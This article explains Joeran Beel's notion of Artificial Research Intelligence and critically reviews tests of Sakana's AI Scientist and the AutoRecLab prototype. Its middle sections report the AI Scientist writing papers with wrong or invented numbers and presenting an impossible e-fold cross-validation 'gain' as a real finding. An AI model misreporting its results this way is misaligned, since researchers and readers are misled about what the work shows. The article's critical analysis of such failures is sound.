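# Joeran Beel on Artificial Research Intelligence and the automation of science

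## Who is Joeran Beel, and what does "Artificial Research Intelligence" mean?

Joeran Beel is a computer scientist who heads the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen in Germany. Beel's field is recommender systems, the software that ranks films, products or articles for a user. Since 2024 Beel has also worked on AI that does scientific research by itself. In *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested one such system, the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in 2024. They also proposed a name for what the system was supposed to achieve. The name, reworded once, is now Artificial Research Intelligence (ARI), and it means AI that is not yet generally intelligent but can do research indistinguishable from human research.

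Systems of this kind run on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If the text is a question, the likely continuation is an answer, which is how ChatGPT works. A research agent adds software that lets the model carry out several steps of a study in a row. The agent searches for papers, edits code, runs it, reads the output and chooses what to try next. The AI Scientist is a research agent that also writes up its results as a paper and then reviews the paper.

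Journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Editors send a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who judge whether the methods are sound and the result is new, then recommend acceptance or rejection. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript and seldom re-run the experiments. If a definition requires that readers be unable to tell a machine's work from a human's, whether a system meets it depends on how closely those readers check.

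### From recommender systems to automated research

A recommender system uses records of what people did, such as the ratings they gave to films, to estimate what each of them would like next. Many algorithms can do this, each with settings that somebody must choose, and the best choice varies from one dataset to the next. Much of Beel's work has gone into making this choice automatically. The technique is called automated machine learning, or AutoML, in which a program tries out algorithms and settings and keeps what works. When Beel came to the University of Siegen in 2020, the university described the plan as software that picks the right algorithm itself, and Beel wanted the result to be as easy to use as Gmail.

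A 2024 study gave Beel some grounds for confidence in automation. Tobias Vente and Beel compared 60 algorithms on 14 datasets, leaving every setting at its default as an inexperienced user would. According to the abstract on the Intelligent Systems Group's publication list, AutoML libraries came first on six datasets and ordinary recommender libraries on three. Auto-Surprise, which automates the choice of algorithm for recommender systems, came first on the other five. Automation therefore helped the novice more often than not, which is a weaker result than beating an expert. Beel's *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) adds a second argument, about what researchers do when nobody automates the tuning. A new method looks good against a badly tuned rival, and 63.6% of surveyed papers that used the LensKit library either had not tuned their settings or did not report doing so.

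With AutoML, a person still has to pose the question, choose what to compare and write up the answer. *From AutoRecSys to AutoRecLab* (Beel, Gipp and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing tools as working inside a "human-defined sandbox", which ARI systems aim to expand. In that sense ARI continues the older work, but it leaves many more of the decisions to the machine.

Around 2010, Beel, Bela Gipp and Erik Wilde showed that authors could game the rankings of Google Scholar, the search engine for academic papers, with invisible text, manipulated citations and even computer-generated nonsense papers. Beel coined the term "academic search engine optimization" for tuning papers to such rankings. In a 2025 post for the Intelligent Systems Group, Beel compared this manipulation with the way AI systems such as the AI Scientist remix existing knowledge and present it as new. Beel argued that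 in both cases, algorithmic shortcuts can distort who gets academic credit.

The comparison works well for how the AI Scientist checks whether an idea is new. It searches a database of papers for keywords, and Google Scholar's ranking relied on keywords and citation counts, so both substitute matching for judgement. The comparison works less well for the remixing. The Google Scholar tricks needed somebody who wanted to cheat, while a research agent that repeats an old idea may simply have failed to find it. The post reports a dispute on this point. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi found that up to a third of the AI-generated papers they examined reused earlier ideas without credit. The team behind the AI Scientist replied that many of the missing citations were omissions of a kind common among human authors.

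### How the paper and its term came about

The 2025 paper grew out of a sabbatical visit Beel made in October 2024 to WING, Kan's group at the National University of Singapore, which works on information retrieval (search) and language processing. According to WING's short account, *Assessing the AI Scientist*, they installed and tried Sakana's system during the visit, and Baumgart, an undergraduate at Siegen, joined remotely as a research assistant. Baumgart did all the coding and ran the experiments.

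The first version of the preprint, posted on 20 February 2025, used the term "Artificial General Research Intelligence" (AGRI) for autonomous research agents. Hours earlier, Google had announced its AI Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses to human researchers, and Beel and his co-authors took this as a sign of growing interest in such agents. The second version dropped "General", which suits the idea better because the definition describes a system that has not reached general intelligence.

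The final article, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, no longer has the term "Artificial Research Intelligence" in its title, though its abstract does. SIGIR Forum (2025), the publication of a professional society for information retrieval, listed the article among the opinion papers in its June issue. That label fits the article's forecasts, proposals and claims about general intelligence better than its test of the AI Scientist, which rests on original experiments.

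### Imitation, autonomy and quality

Across these texts Beel and the co-authors describe the goal in several ways.

| Wording | Where it occurs | What decides whether a system qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Research "indistinguishable from human research" | Beel and colleagues, first version | Whether a reader can tell the difference |
| Research "without human intervention" | Beel and colleagues, first version; the abstract in Beel and colleagues has "autonomously" | How much a person has to do |
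| "Scientific AGI", autonomous research "at human-level quality" | Beel and colleagues, first version, on benchmarks | Whether the research is good and the machine did it alone |
| Research "at a near-human level" | Beel and colleagues, October 2025 | Presumably quality, with a lower bar |

These similar phrases describe different tests. "Indistinguishable" is a test of imitation, like Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. "Without human intervention" is a test of autonomy, not of the quality of the output. "Human-level quality" requires sound research, which a paper can contain without looking as if a human wrote it.

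Suppose a program is asked to make a recommender system use less energy. It produces a seven-page paper, with a chart and a few references, reporting that a new way of training saves energy without reducing accuracy. The comparison is worthless because the program never ran the old method under the same conditions. A reviewer with twenty minutes reads the abstract, glances at the chart and assumes that a student wrote the paper in a hurry. The paper therefore passes the imitation test, but it fails the quality test, and anyone who opened the code would see why. Autonomy can't be judged from the paper, because it depends on who wrote the code the program started from. Beel and colleagues reported an error of this kind in their test of the AI Scientist.

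SciGen, an older program that strings together computer-science jargon, shows the difference between the tests even more clearly. It needed almost no human help, and its nonsense papers fooled some reviewers and got into some conferences, but they contained no research. Beel and colleagues cite it as a warning, and add that modern AI papers, unlike SciGen's, are often "indistinguishable from human writing". That is a much weaker property than being indistinguishable from human research, and the gap between the two accounts for much of the difficulty in saying how close ARI is.

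Conversely, a program might find a correct and important result by a route so long that no person would have taken it. It would fail as an imitation of human research, but it would be odd to refuse to call it research intelligence for that reason.

One could improve the imitation test by specifying a judge who knows the field and may inspect the code and repeat the runs. A flawed paper would then seldom pass unless humans in the comparison group made the same mistakes. But the definition doesn't specify which humans belong in that group. Beel and colleagues liken the AI Scientist's work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate, and expect later systems to match dedicated Master's or PhD students. The system might already qualify if compared with a careless undergraduate, but it plainly did not if compared with a good doctoral student.

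The October 2025 wording does not resolve this, because "near-human" does not specify how near, or near to whom. The paper also uses the term ARI in two ways. In some places it describes "emerging" ARI systems that are beginning to do research autonomously, and elsewhere it treats ARI as something still to be achieved, now "within sight". Whether ARI has arrived therefore depends on which test is used. The most demanding of the four, autonomous work at human-level quality, is probably the one worth keeping, because it is the only one that a fluent but wrong paper cannot pass.

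### Is ARI a step toward superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Beel and colleagues link ARI to both, and they strengthened the link as they revised the paper. In the first version, they called autonomous research a "major milestone" toward AGI and "even Super Intelligence", but ended the abstract by leaving open whether AGRI would become a "stepping stone to AGI". In the abstract of the published article, they call ARI "a prerequisite to achieving Super Intelligence" and end by leaving open only whether and when ARI will arrive.

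There is little argument for the claim that ARI leads to AGI. The first version argues that research tools will improve, because the AI Scientist's faults look like technical hurdles and such tools benefit from rapid progress in the language models they are built on. It also says that machines able to do the whole of research would transform science, which is plausible. Neither point shows that ARI leads to AGI. The point about language models even suggests the opposite order, in which general models improve first and research ability follows.

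One could argue that ARI is a milestone because research requires many abilities, including reading, planning, programming and criticism, so a system that has them all must already be fairly general. One could also argue that a system able to do research on AI can help build a successor that does the same work better. The second argument is stronger, but it requires more than ARI as Beel and his co-authors define it. The research has to concern AI, it has to be good, and its findings have to add up to large improvements. A machine that writes passable papers on film recommendations would meet the imitation test without advancing AI. The breadth of abilities is weaker evidence than it looks, since a program can complete every stage of a study in one small area and be useless outside it. The test by Beel and his co-authors covered a single dataset and one narrow area of recommender research,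 so it isn't evidence either way.

"Prerequisite" is a stronger claim than "milestone", because it means that superintelligence cannot come without ARI. In one sense this is close to true by definition, since a system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work must be able to do research. But that only makes research ability a part of superintelligence. To show that ARI must come earlier, Beel would need to explain why human researchers, perhaps with much narrower tools, could not build superintelligence before ARI exists. Neither the first version nor the published abstract explains this.

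### Who uses the term

Others described the idea long before it had this name. The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* gives "discovery science" as the traditional term for applying AI to science and dates it to the 1960s. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), which came out more than a year before the term AGRI appeared, describes AI that can conduct research as a key goal of the field since its beginnings. Beel, Kan and Baumgart added a label for a level of ability, separate from any particular system.

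The label does not seem to have caught on. Gipp, Vente and Philipp Meister, who had no part in the first paper, used ARI as Beel's co-authors in October 2025, but there is no clear sign of its use beyond his co-authors, though scattered uses may exist. Other writers mostly use the name of Sakana's product, "AI Scientist", as a common noun. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) does so in its title, and Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, written for the British research funder ARIA, note that people often call such systems "AI Scientists". Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, call what their open-source system does "autonomous research", while *ARAC* (2026), a benchmark for similar systems, uses "auto-research".

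Beel's own usage has also changed. The June 2026 post on ACM's AI policy makes a long argument for automating research without mentioning ARI. It uses "AI4Science" and AutoRecLab, which is Beel and colleagues' name for an autonomous recommender-systems lab. A later paper on the Intelligent Systems Group's site uses "AI Scientists" in its title, a question about whether they can defend their methods.

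## What did the test of Sakana's AI Scientist show?

Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist in 2024 as the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery". The company claimed that the system could run the whole life cycle of machine-learning research "without any human intervention except for initial preparation", that a paper would cost about $15, and that the built-in reviewer worked "with near-human accuracy". It also admitted to "occasional flaws". Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, noted that the most positive reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information and not tried the software. When Beel and his co-authors ran it themselves, they got seven complete papers for $42, all of which they thought reputable journals and conferences would probably reject.

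### How the first version works

The 2024 version of the AI Scientist (v1) needs a template, most of which the user has to write. Beel and colleagues had assumed that a prompt would be enough to start it. The template includes a prompt with the research goal, which in this test was to find new ways of making a recommender algorithm more energy-efficient. It also includes working Python code, in a special format, that trains and tests the algorithm and draws the charts. The user adds a few seed ideas as examples, each scored for interest, feasibility and novelty, though the scores had no apparent effect. The last part is a page layout for the paper, for which Sakana's default was enough.

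The team supplied code that used a simple algorithm, FunkSVD, and MovieLens-100k, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings. FunkSVD gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's list and the film's list entry by entry and adds up the products. It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting them slightly after each known rating to reduce the error. The score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap in stars between the predicted and the real rating, so lower is better.

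Given a template, v1 goes through five steps.

1. A language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposes research ideas. Beel and colleagues supplied two seed ideas and got ten new ones.
2. The system checks each idea for novelty by sending keyword queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. It gets up to ten results per query and can repeat the search up to ten times. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.
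3. Aider, a separate coding assistant that also runs on a language model, edits the user's code to carry out the idea, in up to five iterations.
4. The system writes up the results as a paper.
5. A reviewer agent extracts the text of the paper, without the figures and tables, and returns strengths, weaknesses, scores and a recommendation to accept or reject.

Baumgart, who operated the system, was a third-year bachelor's student with strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning. Installation took about five hours. Beel and colleagues call their set-up time a lower bound because, they say, a typical user would have more expertise. That seems backwards, since a more expert user should need less time.

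### Twelve ideas, all labelled novel

The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas novel, including the two seed ideas that its users had typed in. At least four were already known. One was micro-batching, in which the algorithm adjusts its numbers after a small group of ratings instead of after each one. Another was adaptive learning rates, a seed idea that the team had chosen knowing it wasn't new. In earlier trial runs, the system had occasionally labelled an idea as not novel. Beel and colleagues don't say whether each of the twelve was novel, so their test yields no error rate. But because the system gave all twelve the same label, its novelty check was no help in choosing among them.

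They suspect that the cause is keyword matching, which can miss an old idea under a new name. This explanation doesn't fit the other seed idea, e-fold cross-validation. Semantic Scholar already had papers that used that exact term, so a search for it would have found them. Either the language model chose poor search terms or it misjudged the results, and a better database wouldn't fix either problem.

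*Nature* discussed the problem in an August 2025 feature on AI-driven research and interviewed Beel for it. In a post for the Intelligent Systems Group, Beel repeated the feature's argument that reducing originality to an algorithmic search is simplistic, because such a search lacks an expert's tacit knowledge. By Beel's account, the feature also covered researchers such as Byeongjun Park, who had come across AI-generated manuscripts with methods that closely resembled their own but weren't similar enough to count as plagiarism. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, said that one can often detect copied text but can almost never prove that an idea was stolen.

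Gupta and Pruthi found such cases in up to a third of the AI-generated papers they tested, and their paper won an award at the language-processing conference ACL. The Sakana team replied that human authors often leave out such citations too. That is a fair point about blame, and showing that the machine does worse than people would require the same count for human papers. But the reply is no defense of the novelty check, which is meant to catch earlier work before anyone writes a paper. A missing citation misleads a reader who takes an old idea for a new one just as much whether a person or a program left it out, and a program that writes papers for a few dollars each can leave out far more citations.

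### Failed experiments and an impossible result

Five of the twelve experiments (42%) never ran, because Aider could not fix its own coding errors and often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Both seed ideas ran, so all five failures were among the ten ideas that the system had generated itself, a failure rate of 50%. One of the five was micro-batching, the best-known example of an idea that the system wrongly labelled as novel, so it never became a paper.

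Even the experiments that ran did not always produce sound results, as the e-fold experiment shows. Cross-validation measures how accurate a model is. In the usual form, k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one of them and tests it on the one left out. The researcher repeats this until every fold has served as the test, then averages the k scores. With k = 5, this takes five training runs. E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed k with an adjustable number, e, and saves energy by stopping when further folds would add little.

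Suppose, with invented numbers, that five folds give errors of 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. The k-fold estimate is their average, 0.95. A procedure that stops after the first two folds gives 0.93 and skips three training runs. The model is the same in both cases, and the error is lower only because the first two folds happened to be easier. Using fewer folds takes less computation and may make the estimate less reliable, but it can't improve the recommendations.

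The AI Scientist nevertheless made e-fold cross-validation appear superior to k-fold. Using e-fold could yield a lower number, but it could not have improved performance. The system mistakenly left e at 2 throughout instead of trying 2, 3, 4 and 5 as planned, and it failed to re-run the k-fold baseline for comparison. In the first version of their preprint, Beel and colleagues suggested that statistical noise or a faulty baseline run might explain the apparent gain. The AI Scientist wrote up the result as a paper, whereas anyone who understood what cross-validation is for would have gone back to look for the error.

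Beel and colleagues also measured how much Aider changed the code, which started at 6,260 characters. In the seven experiments that ran, Aider added an average of 529 characters, or 8%, in the first iteration, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. The average over all five iterations was about 160 characters, or 2.6% of the original code. The abstract mistakenly gives 8% as the average for each iteration, and Beel and colleagues kept this error in the abstract of the SIGIR Forum article.

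The corrected figure helps their case that the system changes little. But the measure is weak because it counts only the net change in length. The count would be zero if Aider replaced ten lines with ten different lines of the same length, or changed e from 2 to 3. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its scientific importance.

### The manuscripts and the automated reviewer

The seven papers were six to eight pages long and looked like research papers. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated passages or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across all seven dated from 2020 or later. The e-fold paper cited none of the existing work on e-fold cross-validation.

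One paper presented a supposedly energy-efficient algorithm with a better RMSE and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116. It did not test whether the one-second difference was meaningful, and it did not address an increase in memory use. In their abstract, Beel and colleagues describe an experiment, apparently this one, as "consuming more computational resources". The algorithm used more memory but not more training time, so the abstract makes weak evidence of efficiency sound like a plain contradiction of it.

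The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, which was probably right, but it missed the most serious errors. It often criticized the research for using a single small dataset. The criticism was valid, but this limitation came from the template, which contained only that dataset.

Beel and colleagues then gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted and five rejected. They report that it rejected nine, "including four that had been accepted by human reviewers", and that the only paper it accepted was one that humans had rejected. These counts cannot all be right. If it accepted a paper that humans had rejected, its nine rejections must include all five that humans had accepted, not four. If four is correct, the paper it accepted must be one that humans had also accepted. The same counts appear in the first version and the revised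 preprint, and the SIGIR Forum abstract leaves out the reviewer test.

| Assumption | The five papers humans accepted | The five papers humans rejected | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one acceptance went to a paper that humans had rejected | Rejects 5 | Rejects 4, accepts 1 | 4 of 10 |
| The reviewer rejected only four of the papers that humans had accepted | Rejects 4, accepts 1 | Rejects 5 | 6 of 10 |

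A rule that rejected every paper would have agreed with the humans on five of the ten. On either reading, the reviewer did about as well as that rule, far below "near-human accuracy".

Ten papers is a small sample, however, and Sakana AI has benchmarked its automated reviewer on thousands of human decisions. Human decisions are also inconsistent. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Beel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would prefer to compare AI reviews with expert evaluations of their consistency and validity. The automated reviewer's failure to detect invented numbers and missing sections, which are undisputed faults, is stronger evidence against it than its disagreement with human decisions.

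### What a paper cost

The $42 covered OpenAI's fees for the main experiments, including the seven papers and their reviews, which comes to $6 per paper. Beel and colleagues give the cost as $6 to $15, but they measured only the $6. The $15 is Sakana's claim, which they considered realistic for more complex experiments.

Human labor was the larger expense. Writing the template took 15 hours, and thinking up seed ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results took about ten more, for a total of about 3.5 hours for each of the seven papers (4.3 with the five hours of installation). A second batch on the same template would take less time per paper, but a new research question would take more because someone would have to write new code. In its short account, WING, Kan's group, mentions weaknesses that needed "much handholding", which is more consistent with 25 hours of work than with Sakana's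 phrase "initial preparation".

Beel and colleagues conclude from these hours that the AI Scientist is 3 to 11 times faster than a human researcher. They estimate that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours for a paper of this quality and an undergraduate at least 20 to 40. The range comes from dividing the lowest estimate for an experienced researcher, 10 hours, and the highest figure for an undergraduate, 40 hours, by the 3.5 hours of human work. Nobody timed a researcher or a student doing the task. The ratio excludes the machine's running time. It also excludes the time somebody would need to find and correct the errors, which could easily exceed the time saved for a paper with invented results.

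### Unfit for unsupervised research, yet a milestone

Beel and colleagues conclude that the AI Scientist "cannot critically assess its own results" and is therefore unsuitable for research without human oversight. They add that such tools currently have little practical value. But they also call the system a significant leap forward and a milestone toward ARI.

The two verdicts use different standards. The system failed when measured against Sakana's claims or against what a reader needs from a paper. The praise is relative to a few years earlier, when research automation was, in their words, "nearly nonexistent". By that standard, it was new for one program to get from an idea to a formatted paper, even a bad one, and to do it for $6. Both judgements are reasonable. But "milestone" also implies further progress, which the experiments can't show because they tested only one version of the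 system with one language model.

Beel and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether the faults are fundamental. Early on, they call them "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers", but after the e-fold example they write of a "fundamental limitation". Perhaps they mean that the limitation was fundamental to v1 and that later systems could overcome it. This has proved correct for the template, since Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), the team behind the system, describe a later mode that works without human-written code. Recognizing an absurd result is a harder problem than removing the template, which was a matter of software design. The e-fold error went unnoticed because no part of the system checked whether the result made sense.

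Praising the system's "level of autonomy" is also odd, because the team spent 15 of the 25 human hours on the template. In writing it, they chose the dataset, the algorithm and the measure of success, which is a large part of designing a study.

### One dataset, one field and one template

Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one research area and one template. Some of their findings don't depend on these choices. Anyone who ran v1 as released had to supply a template, the novelty check relied on keyword queries, and the reviewer could not read figures. But another language model or different starting code could have changed the failure rate and the share of papers with invented numbers. Sakana had optimized its pipeline for deep learning on graphics processors, whereas FunkSVD runs on an ordinary processor. In the first version of their paper, the team also listed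 manual adaptations for hardware and troubleshooting among the limitations, but they later left these out.

Twelve experiments are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 72%.

Papoyan (2025) partially replicated the test in *AI Scientist in Practice*, using the same language model, dataset and algorithm, and got similar results. Three of eight experiments failed, the system labelled four of five known ideas as novel, and the median paper had four references. The replication makes it less likely that the original findings were a fluke, but it does not show that they hold in other fields. It is also not fully independent, because Papoyan was a student at Beel's university. Papoyan also mistook the 3.5 hours of human work for the program's running time.

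Neither study had readers judge the papers blind. Beel and colleagues knew where every paper came from, and they likened the system's output to an undergraduate's without comparing it with any student papers. They believe that many reviewers who looked only superficially would struggle to tell the output from human work, but testing whether it is "indistinguishable", the word used in their definition of ARI, would require a blind comparison.

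## How far does Beel expect research to be automated, and what has happened since?

Beel expects AI to take over much of the work at every stage of research, from finding a question to writing the paper. In the 2025 preprint on the AI Scientist, Beel and colleagues forecast that later systems would reliably generate ideas, run complex experiments and draft good papers "with minimal human oversight". They thought AI could "soon" produce research indistinguishable from that of dedicated Master's or PhD students. Since then, Beel's group has built its own system, which turns a written request into a working experiment for about a dollar. The system doesn't choose the question, and people still have to judge whether the answer is meaningful.

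### The 2025 forecast

The forecast rests on the claims that the AI Scientist's faults were technical hurdles, not fundamental barriers, and that research agents improve along with their language models. Better models should reduce coding errors. They may help less with nonsensical results, because a better model can also defend them more convincingly. The claim that the faults are technical hurdles is also hard to refute, since anyone can describe a persistent fault as one that nobody has fixed yet. Testing it requires checking which faults have disappeared as the systems improved.

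Beel and colleagues also thought that researchers who ignored ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot were already at a disadvantage in early 2025. They predicted that these researchers would soon resemble someone working with a typewriter and a calculator. They offered no measurements of this disadvantage.

By June 2026 Beel had gone further, writing in *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* that not using AI "will soon look irresponsible in many settings". The best support for this is Beel's work on automated tuning, which helps researchers avoid unfair comparisons with badly tuned rival methods. But that work supports using tools with a good record, and Beel concedes in the same post that research agents have not earned the trust people place in Excel and may never do so.

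Beel and colleagues also warned that junior researchers could come to rely too heavily on AI suggestions. They cited a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, which reported that AI made scientists more productive but that 82% of them were less satisfied with their jobs. In May 2025, three months after the first version of Beel and colleagues' preprint appeared, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Automation may still make research less satisfying, but this study is not reliable evidence that it does.

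### Research as a recommendation problem

In October 2025 Beel, Gipp, Vente, Baumgart and Meister applied the general forecast to their own field. They called on recommender-systems researchers to build AutoRecLab, a system that would read the literature, find an open problem, design and run experiments, draft a paper, and keep a record of its work. People would oversee most of the research at first, but in the long run AI agents would work "mostly independently".

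Their main argument for this field doing it is that research is itself a recommendation problem. A film site chooses what to show next based on what a user has already watched, then learns from the response. Similarly, a research agent chooses the next hypothesis, dataset or analysis based on earlier results, within limits on money and time, and learns from the outcome. Beel and colleagues conclude that recommender researchers already have methods that would help build such an agent.

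As an invented example, suppose an agent has ten hours of computing time left. It can tune an existing algorithm, which takes two hours and has an 80% chance of a modest finding worth 1 point. It can run a full test of a new algorithm, which takes eight hours and has a 20% chance of a finding worth 10 points. Or it can spend two hours on a pilot of the new algorithm, which scores no points but shows whether the full test would succeed.

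| Plan for the ten hours | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Tune five existing algorithms | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| Run the full test at once, then tune one algorithm | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| Run the pilot, then the full test if the pilot succeeds, or tune four algorithms if it fails | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (4 × 0.8) = 4.56 |

An agent that ranked the options by immediate benefit would put the pilot last, although it is the best first step. Recommender researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation (choosing what already looks good) and exploration (trying something uncertain to learn from it). They have studied it for years because if a site only shows people what they already like, its operators never learn what else those people might enjoy.

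A real agent would have to estimate the probabilities and points in this example. A film site can do that from millions of clicks, but a research group gets only a few results, which arrive slowly and often come from different conditions. Beel and colleagues recognize this difficulty, and their list of problems to solve includes experiments that nobody has run and new fields without data. An agent also cannot rank a new algorithm until somebody invents it, whereas the films already exist.

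The score can also mislead, since an agent rewarded for lower error would have ranked the AI Scientist's faulty e-fold experiment near the top. And the description fits almost any series of choices under uncertainty, including a doctor's choice of medical tests. The argument is therefore a good reason to try recommender methods in research agents, but a weaker reason to think that recommender researchers are especially well placed to build them.

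Beel and colleagues also answer the objection that their field is unusually hard to automate because it studies people. In some of its experiments, researchers show real users different versions of a service and compare how the users behave. Beel and colleagues reply that if AI can propose a new biomedical experiment, there is little fundamental reason why it couldn't propose a new recommendation algorithm. That is convincing for proposing ideas, but an agent running these experiments would still need thousands of users, permission to experiment on them and some way of protecting their privacy.

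### The AutoRecLab prototype

The group presented a first prototype at the RecSys conference in September 2026. *AutoRecLab* (Baumgart, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a research request in ordinary language and writes and runs the code for it. The program uses the group's own software, OmniRec, which gives access to more than 230 datasets and several recommender libraries. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the language model.

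AutoRecLab works in three stages.

1. It turns the request into two lists of requirements. One describes a small, fast experiment, usually with a single dataset and algorithm, and the other covers everything the user asked for.
2. It writes code for the small experiment, looking up the libraries' documentation so that it is less likely to invent commands that don't exist. It runs each version of the code, and a language model then decides which requirements the version meets and whether it has bugs.
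3. It extends the prototype step by step into the full experiment, running and checking every revision. The user gets the code, charts, logs and a written summary.

The second stage is a tree search, in which each version of the code can branch into several revisions. A version's score is the share of requirements it meets, so one that meets nine out of twelve scores 0.75. AutoRecLab first decides whether to continue from a buggy or a bug-free version. It then picks either the highest-scoring version or a random one, so that it doesn't get stuck if the highest-scoring version can't be improved. The search ends when a version meets every requirement or the program reaches a set number of attempts. The search is a small instance of the exploration that Beel and colleagues had described, but it ranks versions of code rather than research questions.

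In the main demonstration, the team asked AutoRecLab to compare ways of turning star ratings into likes, such as counting only ratings above three or only those above four. It derived 22 requirements and wrote 169 lines of code, for $0.76 in language-model fees. The team then asked it to compare six standard algorithms, with three runs on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Best scores of the prototypes | Prototypes classed as bug-free | Final experiments classed as bug-free |
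|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.60 to 0.88 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Amazon musical instruments | 0.38 to 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Amazon video games | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Eight of the nine final experiments were free of bugs, according to the language model that checked them, and each experiment cost about $1. Four of the nine prototypes had bugs, and the last stage turned three of those four into bug-free final versions. But no prototype met all its requirements, even after eight attempts. Baumgart and colleagues report no such score for the final experiments, so the table doesn't show how fully these carried out the request. The $1 figure appears to leave out computing time, and the final stage of the eight successful runs took between 16 and 34 hours.

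Using a language model as the judge is a weakness because it may miss the same mistakes a language model makes when writing the code. More importantly, Baumgart and colleagues report that some of the analyses were not scientifically meaningful, though they don't say how many. Code can run without errors and still make a worthless comparison, as it did in the AI Scientist's e-fold experiment.

AutoRecLab's one failure in nine is not directly comparable with the AI Scientist's five in twelve, because the tasks were different. The AI Scientist had to carry out research ideas, most of them its own, whereas AutoRecLab compared standard algorithms at a person's request. AutoRecLab also had a newer language model and software made for the field. In another trial, it examined how the random division of users into training and test data affects the scores. It reproduced the broad trends of an earlier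 human study, which is a useful check but not a discovery.

Under the definitions of ARI, the prototype provides evidence of autonomy in the steps between a study's question and its interpretation. The imitation test doesn't apply because the prototype doesn't search the literature or write papers. Its makers' own caveat counts against it on quality. In the version on their group's website, Baumgart and colleagues fairly describe it as an early proof of concept and not a realization of the full vision.

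### Why do a PhD?

On 27 September 2026, Beel gave a keynote to doctoral students at the RecSys conference in Minneapolis. In its title, he asked why anyone should spend four years on a PhD when AI does recommender experiments for $1. He called the title deliberately provocative in a post for the Intelligent Systems Group. The $1 figure matches the cost of an AutoRecLab run.

Even when an experiment costs a dollar, somebody has to decide what to test and notice if the result is meaningless. Learning to do these things is a large part of a PhD. In June 2026 Beel similarly said that judgment, taste, theory, problem selection and interpretation should remain work for people. But the plan for AutoRecLab includes finding problems and interpreting results, so Beel's division of labor describes the near future better than the long run. If AutoRecLab did everything its designers hope, AI could do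 much of the work that Beel wants to keep for people, and the question in the keynote's title would be much harder to answer.

The training of researchers is a more immediate problem. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that learning the software libraries helps researchers understand the choices they make in an experiment. A student who lets AutoRecLab write all the code saves weeks of work but may be less able to tell when the code tests the wrong thing.

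*A RecSys Paper for $20*, by Beel, Gipp, Vente, Baumgart, Meister and Sinan Pourazari, was a workshop contribution at the same conference on 28 September. Its subtitle repeats the call to build, evaluate and govern autonomous labs. The price in the title probably comes from the October 2025 paper, in which Beel and colleagues put the AI Scientist's computing costs at less than $20 per paper, plus at most a few hours of human labor. The title does not mention the labor, which was the larger expense in the 2025 test.

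### The forecast against the record

Soon after the 2025 forecast, a paper generated by The AI Scientist v2 passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It was one of three papers the system produced for the workshop, and by Beel and colleagues' account, the reviewers did not know that a machine had written it. The team later withdrew the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* adds that the conference's leadership and the workshop's organizers cooperated fully and that a university ethics board approved the study.

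Beel and colleagues called the acceptance a "historic milestone". The acceptance is the most direct evidence so far on the imitation test, and it supports the forecast. But only one of three papers was accepted, and at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality, since conferences have accepted SciGen's nonsense papers, although the AI Scientist v2 did run real experiments.

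The evidence on autonomy is more encouraging, since the AI Scientist can now work without human-written code. *AIGS*, another system in Beel and colleagues' survey of the field, includes an agent that tries to refute hypotheses. This addresses the failure to question results more directly than better coding does.

*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a research agent for large commercial recommender systems, where experiments are slow and complicated to run. The agent records what went wrong and turns it into written instructions for later attempts. As these instructions improved, major fixes fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per round over 31 rounds. That supports Beel's view that failures in running experiments are technical hurdles, though the number of fixes doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running.

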